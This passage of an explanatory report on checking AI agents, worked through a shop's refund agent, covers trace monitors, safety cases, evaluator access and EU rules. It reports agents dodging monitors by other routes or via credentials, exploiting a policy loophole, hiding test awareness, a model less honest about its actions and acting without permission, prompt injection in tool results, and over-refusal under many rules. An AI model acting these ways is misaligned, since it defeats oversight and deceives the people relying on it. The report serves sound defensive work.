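Every field matches the grammar, but the amount should be 4000. The later checks do not catch the error either. The payment tool accepts the refund because the customer did pay €80, and the amount is too low to go to a clerk.

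A check that the amount appears in the email would accept the wrong record and reject the right one, because this email contains "80" and not "40". Order numbers are easier to check. Software can look up whether the order exists and belongs to the sender, which catches many misread order numbers. For the amount, the shop still depends on its sampling test, run with constrained decoding switched on.

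### Rules over a sequence of tool calls

A schema check examines one message, but many rules concern the order of events. Suppose the engineers have made the policy check a separate call and want to enforce the rule "Pay no refund until the policy check has returned 'allowed'." A *trace monitor* is a runtime monitor that applies such rules to the sequence of tool calls.

The engineers can write the rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about order in time:

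(¬pay U allowed) ∨ G ¬pay

Here ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". The rule is that either no payment happens until an "allowed" arrives, or no payment ever happens. Without the second half, a session in which the shop rightly pays nothing would break it.

| Step | Event | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the planner looks up the order | open |
| 2 | the planner tries to pay €40 | violated if the payment runs, so the monitor blocks it |
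| 3 | the policy check returns "allowed" | satisfied |
| 4 | the planner pays €40 | satisfied |

After step 1, the session could still either satisfy or violate the contract. If the payment in step 2 had gone through, no later step could have repaired the violation, so the monitor has to test each call before it runs. ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built for their contracts, removes a blocked call from its record, which returns the verdict to open. It then reports to the agent which contract the call would have broken and, where possible, what to do instead.

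The verdict after step 3 is final for the whole session. If the customer then asks about a lamp, the planner can pay for the lamp using the approval for the mugs. To fix this weakness, the rule should require the approval and the payment to concern the same order.

Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. The rule "Send a confirmation after every refund" becomes G(pay → F confirm), where F means "eventually" and → means "if … then". The confirmation could still come at any time before the session ends, so the monitor never has a reason to block a call. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any action still due and records a violation if the agent does not act. If a stricter rule requires the confirmation to be the very next call, the monitor can block any other call.

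### Three monitors for agents

ContrAgent's rules combine simple facts about each call, such as which tool it uses, whether an argument matches a pattern, and how many calls came before. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the agent is approved to refund up to $42, and ContrAgent blocks its attempt to pay $50. A rule can also compare an argument with a stored value, such as the customer's identity, but it can't use a variable to stand for whichever order a call involves. In exchange, the checks are very fast. After each event, ContrAgent keeps only the part of the rule that remains to be satisfied, so a check takes no longer at the end of a long session than at the beginning.

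Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan as a small program with steps and branches. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that no path gets stuck. One plan for cancelling a flight looks up the reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. Soteria rejects this plan because no step checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

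While the agent runs, Soteria's monitor checks every call again, and the plan gives the agent a way to continue if a call is blocked. The second check is necessary because an agent can depart from its plan. When He and colleagues tested verified plans without the monitor on 50 airline tasks, the agents still broke the rules 12 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash.

Soteria's rules can require a value to come from an earlier result, such as a refund amount from the reservation. The plan check records which tool supplied a value but not which call to that tool. A plan that looks up two reservations could therefore pass even if it refunds one using the other's amount.

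*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this kind of mix-up directly. It is designed for *skills*, packages of instructions and tools an agent can load. Its rules can contain a variable that must have the same value in two steps, so the shop could write "pay for order x only after the policy check has allowed order x". In one example, an agent processing video from a car estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to find moving objects, but validated only the final result. Each call was acceptable by itself, but the rules required the agent to validate the motion estimate before using it. VIGIL identifies the step that used the unchecked estimate.

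| | ContrAgent | Soteria | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 280 customer-service tasks | 207 tasks with each of four models | 152 recorded runs |
| Violations | stopped the agent in 98% of forbidden tasks, against 32% without it | none of its rules broken | detected 69 of 72 violating runs |
| False alarms or lost tasks | completed 90% of permitted tasks, against 91% without it | two models completed fewer tasks on one of three benchmarks | flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs |
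| Cost | typically under 0.6 milliseconds per call | 1.7 to 6.7 times the model costs on airline tasks | 4.38 seconds per run |

These tests differ too much to rank the systems, and each result needs qualification. Xiao and colleagues also applied ContrAgent's rules to recorded runs of 23 models on the same benchmark. For 19 of the models, the rules flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs, but across all 23 they caught only about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from their library. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

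Soteria's monitor blocked violations of the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so its task success is more informative than its perfect record. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, while the best alternative completed 56%. But when they ran GPT-5.4-mini five times with a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a simpler monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

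Most of VIGIL's 4.38 seconds is spent on one call to a language model, which translates the written rules into formal ones. The check itself takes 0.27 seconds, and a company could store the translated rules for reuse. The false alarms are a bigger problem. If a monitor flagged 10% of the shop's harmless emails, the clerks would get about 1,000 extra cases a month, or about 33 hours of work at two minutes each.

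VIGIL was most useful where a violation depended on several steps. A language model that judged the same recorded runs found only 48 of the 72 violations. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually revealed the violation, VIGIL was only slightly better than the best alternative. Li and colleagues also monitored 216 runs with published skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts. In one case, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs after they failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

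### What blocking costs in finished tasks

A monitor that blocks every call is safe but useless. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) therefore favour the *safe success rate* in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, their review of 38 studies of agent safety. This rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a rule. In one study they describe, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the *verifier tax*, but warn that the finding rests on a single study. They give most of the field's main claims their lowest certainty rating.

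ContrAgent's results suggest that the choice of checker strongly affects how many permitted tasks an agent can still complete. In the same customer-service tests, Xiao and colleagues also had a second language model judge every call. It stopped the agent in 98% of forbidden tasks, as ContrAgent did, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones. Putting the rules in the agent's prompt instead prevented 94% of forbidden tasks and let the agent complete 64% of permitted ones. With one or two rules in the prompt, the agent completed 87% of permitted tasks, but with ten or more it completed 18%, mostly because it refused too often.

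One reason for such losses is that false alarms add up over a chain of calls. If each call has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task with 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. The effect of a block then depends on how the agent responds. In the healthcare tasks, ContrAgent gave the agent the reason for each block and let it retry, but the agent sometimes gave up, and success fell from 90% to 83%.

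### Acting on the worst plausible distance

A car has to act within a fraction of a second, so its software cannot simply block a bad distance estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a method that keeps the estimate but acts on it more cautiously. The method uses an inverted perception contract, in which a second network, trained on recorded data, outputs the set of true states that could have produced the current estimate.

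Suppose the camera system estimates that the car ahead is 40 metres away, and the second network gives a range of 31 to 46 metres. The software passes 31 metres to the controller, which brakes earlier than it would at 40. If even the worst distance in the range is harmless, the software passes on the original estimate unchanged.

The researchers tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather and on different roads. The original system broke its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented this in 33 of them (73%), and the corrected trips took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to the second network, whose sets did not always contain the true state. The 73% covers only scenarios in which the original system failed, so we can't tell from it whether the correction sometimes causes failures of its own.

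The method also needs a clear worst state. When one car follows another, a shorter distance is always riskier. But if a lorry is close behind, braking for a car that is really 46 metres away is also dangerous.

The shop can apply the same idea to amounts. If the reader processes an email twice and returns €150 and then €210, the software should treat the request as one for €210 and send it to a clerk.

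### How enforcement fails

Someone has to translate written rules into formal ones, and if the translation is wrong, the monitor reliably enforces the wrong rule. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The monitors above use other languages, but they had the same problem. One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. While auditing their results, He and colleagues also found and corrected wrongly encoded and missing rules in Soteria.

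ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language so a person can compare it with the original. The shop should also write a few short runs by hand, some that obey the rule and some that break it, and confirm that the monitor gives the expected verdict on each. The example with the mugs and the lamp would have exposed the weak refund rule.

Even an accurate translation can leave a loophole. In one airline test without a monitor, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, although the policy did not permit this. Soteria's eligibility rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class, so an agent could satisfy the rule by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade.

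A monitor also can't apply a rule to events it has no record of. VIGIL missed a violation in which an agent ran a script that made an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between the two steps, but the monitor's record contained only the call that started the script. ContrAgent had a similar limit in tests with malicious instructions hidden in tool results. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed its reply.

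The shop can sometimes make such events observable, for example by replacing a script that does several things with separate tools. It can't do this for some conditions, such as whether the reader recorded the right amount.

Blocking an action can be unsafe. For example, a planner might handle an exchange by cancelling the original order and then placing a new one. If the monitor allows the cancellation but blocks the new order, the customer ends up with neither. Soteria's advance check can help because it considers the whole plan before the agent's first irreversible step. ContrAgent can check a tool's result and withhold it from the agent if it is forbidden, but by then the tool has already acted.

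The engineers therefore have to test the fallback as carefully as the normal route. If the monitor crashes, the payment tool should make no payments. If the monitor sends cases to clerks, the shop needs enough clerks to read them, because a tired clerk who approves everything will let the planner's errors through.

A monitor checks only the actions that pass through it, and an agent may have another way to produce the same effect, such as a second tool, a general-purpose command line or a stored password. Engineers should keep payment credentials in the monitored code and out of the agent's reach. To check this, a reviewer can use the agent's own account to attempt a small payment that bypasses the monitor, and confirm that it fails.

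## Judging the evidence in a safety review

When the shop asks a reviewer to approve the refund agent, it may hand over contracts, trace tables, test logs, a proof about the fraud scorer and monitor records. Someone still has to explain why these materials together justify using the agent. That explanation is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and sectors from car making to healthcare have since adopted them.

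A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. "The reader produces a wrong record for at most 1 email in 1,000" is a claim, and a log of several thousand test emails without an error is evidence. The argument explains why the log supports the claim, for example because the testers drew the emails at random, knew the right answers and used the same reader that the shop will run. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

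People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for frontier AI because it links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A model may fail a set of hacking exercises because it can't hack or because the testers gave it poor tools, and only an argument can rule out the second explanation.

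### AMLAS, a method for the learned part

The University of York's method for building such a case is called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

| Stage | What the engineers must show | For the shop's reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | which system requirements the component must satisfy, and in what surroundings | its share of the 5 wrong refunds allowed per 1,000 emails |
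| Requirements | that measurable requirements express this duty | at most 1 wrong record in 1,000, judged by two clerks |
| Data | that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | test emails only, since the supplier holds the training data |
| Learning | why they chose this type of model and these settings | the reasons for choosing the supplier's model |
| Verification | that the model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw | the sampling test |
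| Deployment | that the component still works inside the system, and that the system can cope with its errors | the test of the whole agent, and the monitors |

Each stage provides a reusable pattern of argument, which the engineers fill in with their own evidence. The whole process produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full process to a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake.

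AMLAS mainly concerns networks that engineers train once on labelled examples, so it fits the fraud scorer better than the reader. An AMLAS case assumes that the system's designers gave the component the right requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the claim that the test environment resembles the real one. A complete case can leave both points open, so a reviewer should find out who has checked them.

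### A one-page case for the reader

The main claim is that the current version of the reader gives the planner a wrong record for at most 1 in 1,000 English emails from a customer about one order. The case has to show that the contract measures the right thing, that the reader meets it, and that the test results still apply in use.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
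| One wrong record in 1,000 is a strict enough limit | the failure budget | the planner exceeds its own share |
| When two clerks agree on a record, it matches what the customer asked for (weakest link) | none | both clerks have the same mistaken habit |
| The reader meets its limits | no wrong record and 120 answers of "unclear" in 3,688 random emails, one per customer | the sample missed a common type of email |
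| Nobody adjusted the reader to fit those emails | a log of who opened the test set | an engineer saw the same emails in the support inbox |
| The shop uses the reader it tested | matching version numbers in the test log and the live log | the supplier changes the model and keeps its name |
| The planner can't see the original email | the orchestration code | a developer adds the email for context |
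| New emails resemble the tested ones | a monthly comparison, with a sample for the clerks to check | the shop starts selling something different |

If the clerks and the reader all overlook delivery charges in 3 emails out of 1,000, the test finds no errors, although the reader's error rate is three times what the contract allows. A larger test would not help, because the same clerks would mark it. The shop could instead ask some customers to confirm the amount ("You are requesting €40. Is that right?") and compare their replies with the clerks' records.

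Errors in the reference answers can be large. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical model that made 30% fewer errors when the same three eye specialists resolved their disagreements by adjudication instead of by majority vote.

### Questions to ask of each claim

To check that the evidence is about the deployed version, the reviewer can pick ten live records and trace their version numbers back to the test log. The numbers should cover the model, prompt, output grammar and settings. If the supplier can change the model without changing its name, matching numbers are weaker evidence, so the shop should regularly rerun a fixed set of emails to detect changes.

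*Who wrote the contract, and was it written before the results?* Suppose the reader makes four errors in its first test, and the next day an engineer redefines any amount within €1 of the right one as correct. The new definition may be sensible, but the reader should then have to meet it on new emails. A reviewer can discover the change only if the contract has a dated history. Kumar and Jha observe that specifications for AI systems often lack one. They are developing a prototype called CARMA that links each enforcement decision to a numbered version of the rule and to whoever is responsible for it.

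The reviewer should ask for a list of assumptions that records who checked each one and how, and look for any that nobody has verified. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy warns that assumptions about a system's surroundings are hard to specify and verify. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. The model's overall accuracy could not show whether it worked as well for women as for men.

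A reviewer can ask whether a faulty component would have failed the test. An email reader that gets 5 emails in 1,000 wrong, five times its limit, still has a 37% chance of getting 200 in a row right, so an error-free test of 200 emails is poor evidence that the reader meets its limit. The reviewer can also ask the engineers to test a deliberately faulty reader, such as one that always records the full price of the order. If the faulty reader passes, then passing the test is not good evidence that the real one works.

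The reviewer also has to check that the evidence is relevant to the claim. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer on one image stays the same when each pixel value changes by less than 0.06. The proof may be correct, but it is little evidence of how the network performs in rain.

### What a reviewer needs access to

| Access | What it allows | What the reviewer can do without it |
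|---|---|---|
| Weights | proofs, and swaps of internal states | test the component's behaviour through its normal interface |
| Logs | checking versions and counting blocked actions | send test requests and record the replies and payments |
| Prompts and orchestration code | removing an instruction to measure its effect, and checking what each component receives | vary the requests, which can reveal a fault but seldom its cause |
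| Tool code | comparing each tool's description with what it does | run the tool in isolation and record its network traffic and file changes |
| Test cases and contract history | repeating the test and checking the dates | draw a new sample and hire other clerks |

A reviewer with no special access can still estimate how often the agent pays a wrong refund. But proving a property of the scorer or locating a policy check inside the planner requires the weights, so if the supplier refuses access to them, the safety case should not make either claim.

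On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving conditional access to four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they may see model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems where their evaluation requires it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

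These terms let readers learn where the evidence has gaps. But thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. The provider must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions, and how the software components feed into one another. The provider must also describe the system's data, testing procedures and accuracy measures, and include test reports that the responsible people have signed and dated. The documentation must also cover relevant changes during the system's life.

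The shop's contracts, trace table and test logs would supply much of this. But Annex IV does not set a permitted failure rate, and a diagram can satisfy it even if no one has shown that every component it depicts exists in the trained system. Kumar and Jha criticize such rules more broadly for requiring documents without explaining how to engineer the specifications in them.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A refund agent probably falls into neither group, but the shop can still use Annex IV as a checklist.

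### What frontier developers publish

Developers of the largest models publish *system cards*, reports that outline a model's risks and how the developer tried to reduce them. These can help the shop choose a model, but the shop can't use a score from one as its reader's failure rate, because the card describes the supplier's model alone. The reader also has a prompt and a grammar, and it handles a particular kind of email.

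Full safety cases for such models are still rare. In 2024, Anthropic published examples that it called sketches of the argument structure, and estimated that a full case could easily take hundreds of pages.

OpenAI proposed guidelines on 29 September 2026 for making a safety case before and during training. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts. *Alignment training* includes checking the training tasks so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating. *Containment* keeps the model in an isolated environment, which other models try to break out of. *Monitoring* checks for harmful actions and can automatically pause a training run. OpenAI also recommends storing records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

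One of the guidelines specifies an interface. OpenAI does not want automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, to see the model's written reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide its intentions, which would make the reasoning useless for monitoring.

This interface had already failed during some training of models including GPT-5.4 mini, where OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. A company policy against something is therefore not enough evidence that it did not happen in training. A reviewer would need records of what the graders received.

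The proposal would give outsiders evidence about training that system cards may not contain, if OpenAI publishes it. But it covers only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not the model's later use inside or outside the company, so it would support very little of the shop's case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release.

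### When evidence lapses

Test results and proofs depend on the version and conditions in which the engineers obtained them. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update a component. How much of the other evidence they have to renew depends on the change:

| Change | Sampling tests | Proofs | Internal analyses | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner model | repeat the planner's test and the short test of the whole agent | the scorer's proof still holds | start again, because variables may have moved | replay the example runs and test the fallback |
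| Edited planner prompt | repeat the same tests on new cases | the scorer's proof still holds | repeat the swaps, and refit the alignment map if they fail | update the rules if the policy has changed |
| Tool update | retest the planner if the tool's description or results have changed | check again if the tool prepares the scorer's inputs | repeat if the description has changed, since the planner reads it | check every rule that mentions the tool |
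| Compressed scorer weights | retest on confirmed frauds and honest requests | prove the property again, or limit the difference between the versions | repeat any analysis of the scorer | check every threshold that uses the score |
| Different customers | draw a new sample for every learned component | check that requests are still within the proved ranges | test new kinds of request | measure false alarms and the clerks' workload again |

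A prompt edit needs as much testing as a new model because nobody can predict from the edit's length how it will affect the planner. If the shop changes only the reader, it has to retest the reader and the whole agent, but not the planner.

A change in customers is easy to miss because no engineer makes it. If the shop starts selling €9,000 sofas, the proof about the scorer still holds for the amounts it covered, but it may not cover the new ones.

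According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reviewing its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revising them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Regular reviews help catch gradual changes that nobody notices, but the shop can't wait six months to retest an edited prompt.

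### Comparing an old model with a new one

Suppose the shop is considering a new model for the planner and runs the whole agent on the same 2,000 emails with the old model and with the new one. The agent pays 10 wrong refunds with each model, but 8 of the new model's 10 are on emails that the agent handled correctly with the old model.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,982 | 8 |
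| Old model wrong | 8 | 2 |

Both models made the same number of errors, although the result changed for 16 emails. At the same rates, about 40 of the shop's 10,000 monthly emails would go wrong only with the new model, and another 40 only with the old one.

To judge whether one model is worse overall, the reviewer looks only at the 16 emails on which exactly one model failed. If the models were equally reliable, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed. An 8–8 split is no evidence against the new model. If the new model had failed on 13 of the 16, the reviewer should have been suspicious, because equally reliable models would produce a result at least that bad for the new model only about 1% of the time.

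Although the 16 differences in 2,000 emails split evenly, the new model's true failure rate could plausibly be about 4 in 1,000 higher or lower than the old one's. Neither model has passed the test for the agent's limit of 5 wrong refunds in 1,000, because ten failures in 2,000 emails show only that the true rate is below about 8.5 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

The new failures may also do more harm because the shop has adapted to the old model. Suppose the clerks check every email that mentions several items because the old model often got these wrong. If their checks catch the 8 failures that only the old model makes but none of the others, 2 wrong refunds in 2,000 get through with the old model and 10 with the new one. The reviewer should rerun the comparison with all the shop's checks in place and compare the amounts of money involved.

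A language model can give different answers to the same email, so the engineers should also run the old model twice. If its two runs also differ on about 16 emails, the new failures may be ordinary variation. If they differ on only one or two, the new model has probably changed how the agent handles certain emails, and the engineers should look for what those emails have in common.

An update can make a model worse at something the shop relies on. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about two ways the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it more readily went ahead with a task without asking the user for permission, sometimes using outside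 tools when this might be unsafe. A refund planner with these faults could still pay the right amounts in a sampling test. The shop would also have to check the planner's other actions in its tool logs rather than rely on the planner's own account.

Updating a model can weaken monitors that read its reasoning. In the UK AI Security Institute's measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 but mentioned them less. A monitor that searched for these mentions would have become less useful after the update, even though its code had not changed.

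### Whether safety cases encourage confirmation bias

A team that has to argue its system is safe may look for supporting evidence and stop once the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers similarly criticize *paper safety*, their term for a safety case that only confirms a decision someone has already made.

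A team that wanted approval could easily have left the row about the clerks out of the reader's one-page case. Every remaining claim would then have had evidence, and the case would have looked stronger.

Feakins and colleagues put much of the blame on writing the safety case after development. Passengers can trust an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not only because it didn't crash in tests. The safety case should likewise begin with the ways the system could do harm and record what the developers did about each. In the shop, someone who asked at the start how a customer could receive the wrong amount might have thought of the clerks' habits before anyone designed the test.

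This answers Greenblatt's complaint about cases that developers write at the end well, but starting early does not help with a danger that nobody thinks of. In his comments on OpenAI's guidelines, thezvi has this worry about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempted harmful action as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The shop should treat blocked payments the same way. If the planner's wrong payment calls rise from 2 to 6 in 1,000 and the monitor blocks them all, no customer loses money, but the planner has broken its contract and the agent now depends entirely on the monitor.

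Several remedies give someone a reason to look for faults. Hawkins and colleagues require a model's verifiers to be sufficiently independent of its developers, which for critical systems may mean using a separate organisation. OpenAI's guidelines include dissents and *pre-mortems*, in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is about an outside review of a developer's own safety case.

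A more direct remedy is to write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, and review it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the two would work badly together. The shop could try it cheaply by paying someone to argue that the reader gets more than 1 email in 1,000 wrong. Unlike the developers, that person would have a strong reason to question the clerks' answers.

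Language models could help review long cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that cases can run to several hundred pages and that people still review them mostly by hand. It proposes formal rules that a model can use to review a case, with a person still involved. The reviewer should ask the model for reasons to reject each claim as well as reasons to accept it, as DCIChecker does when it compares tool descriptions with code.
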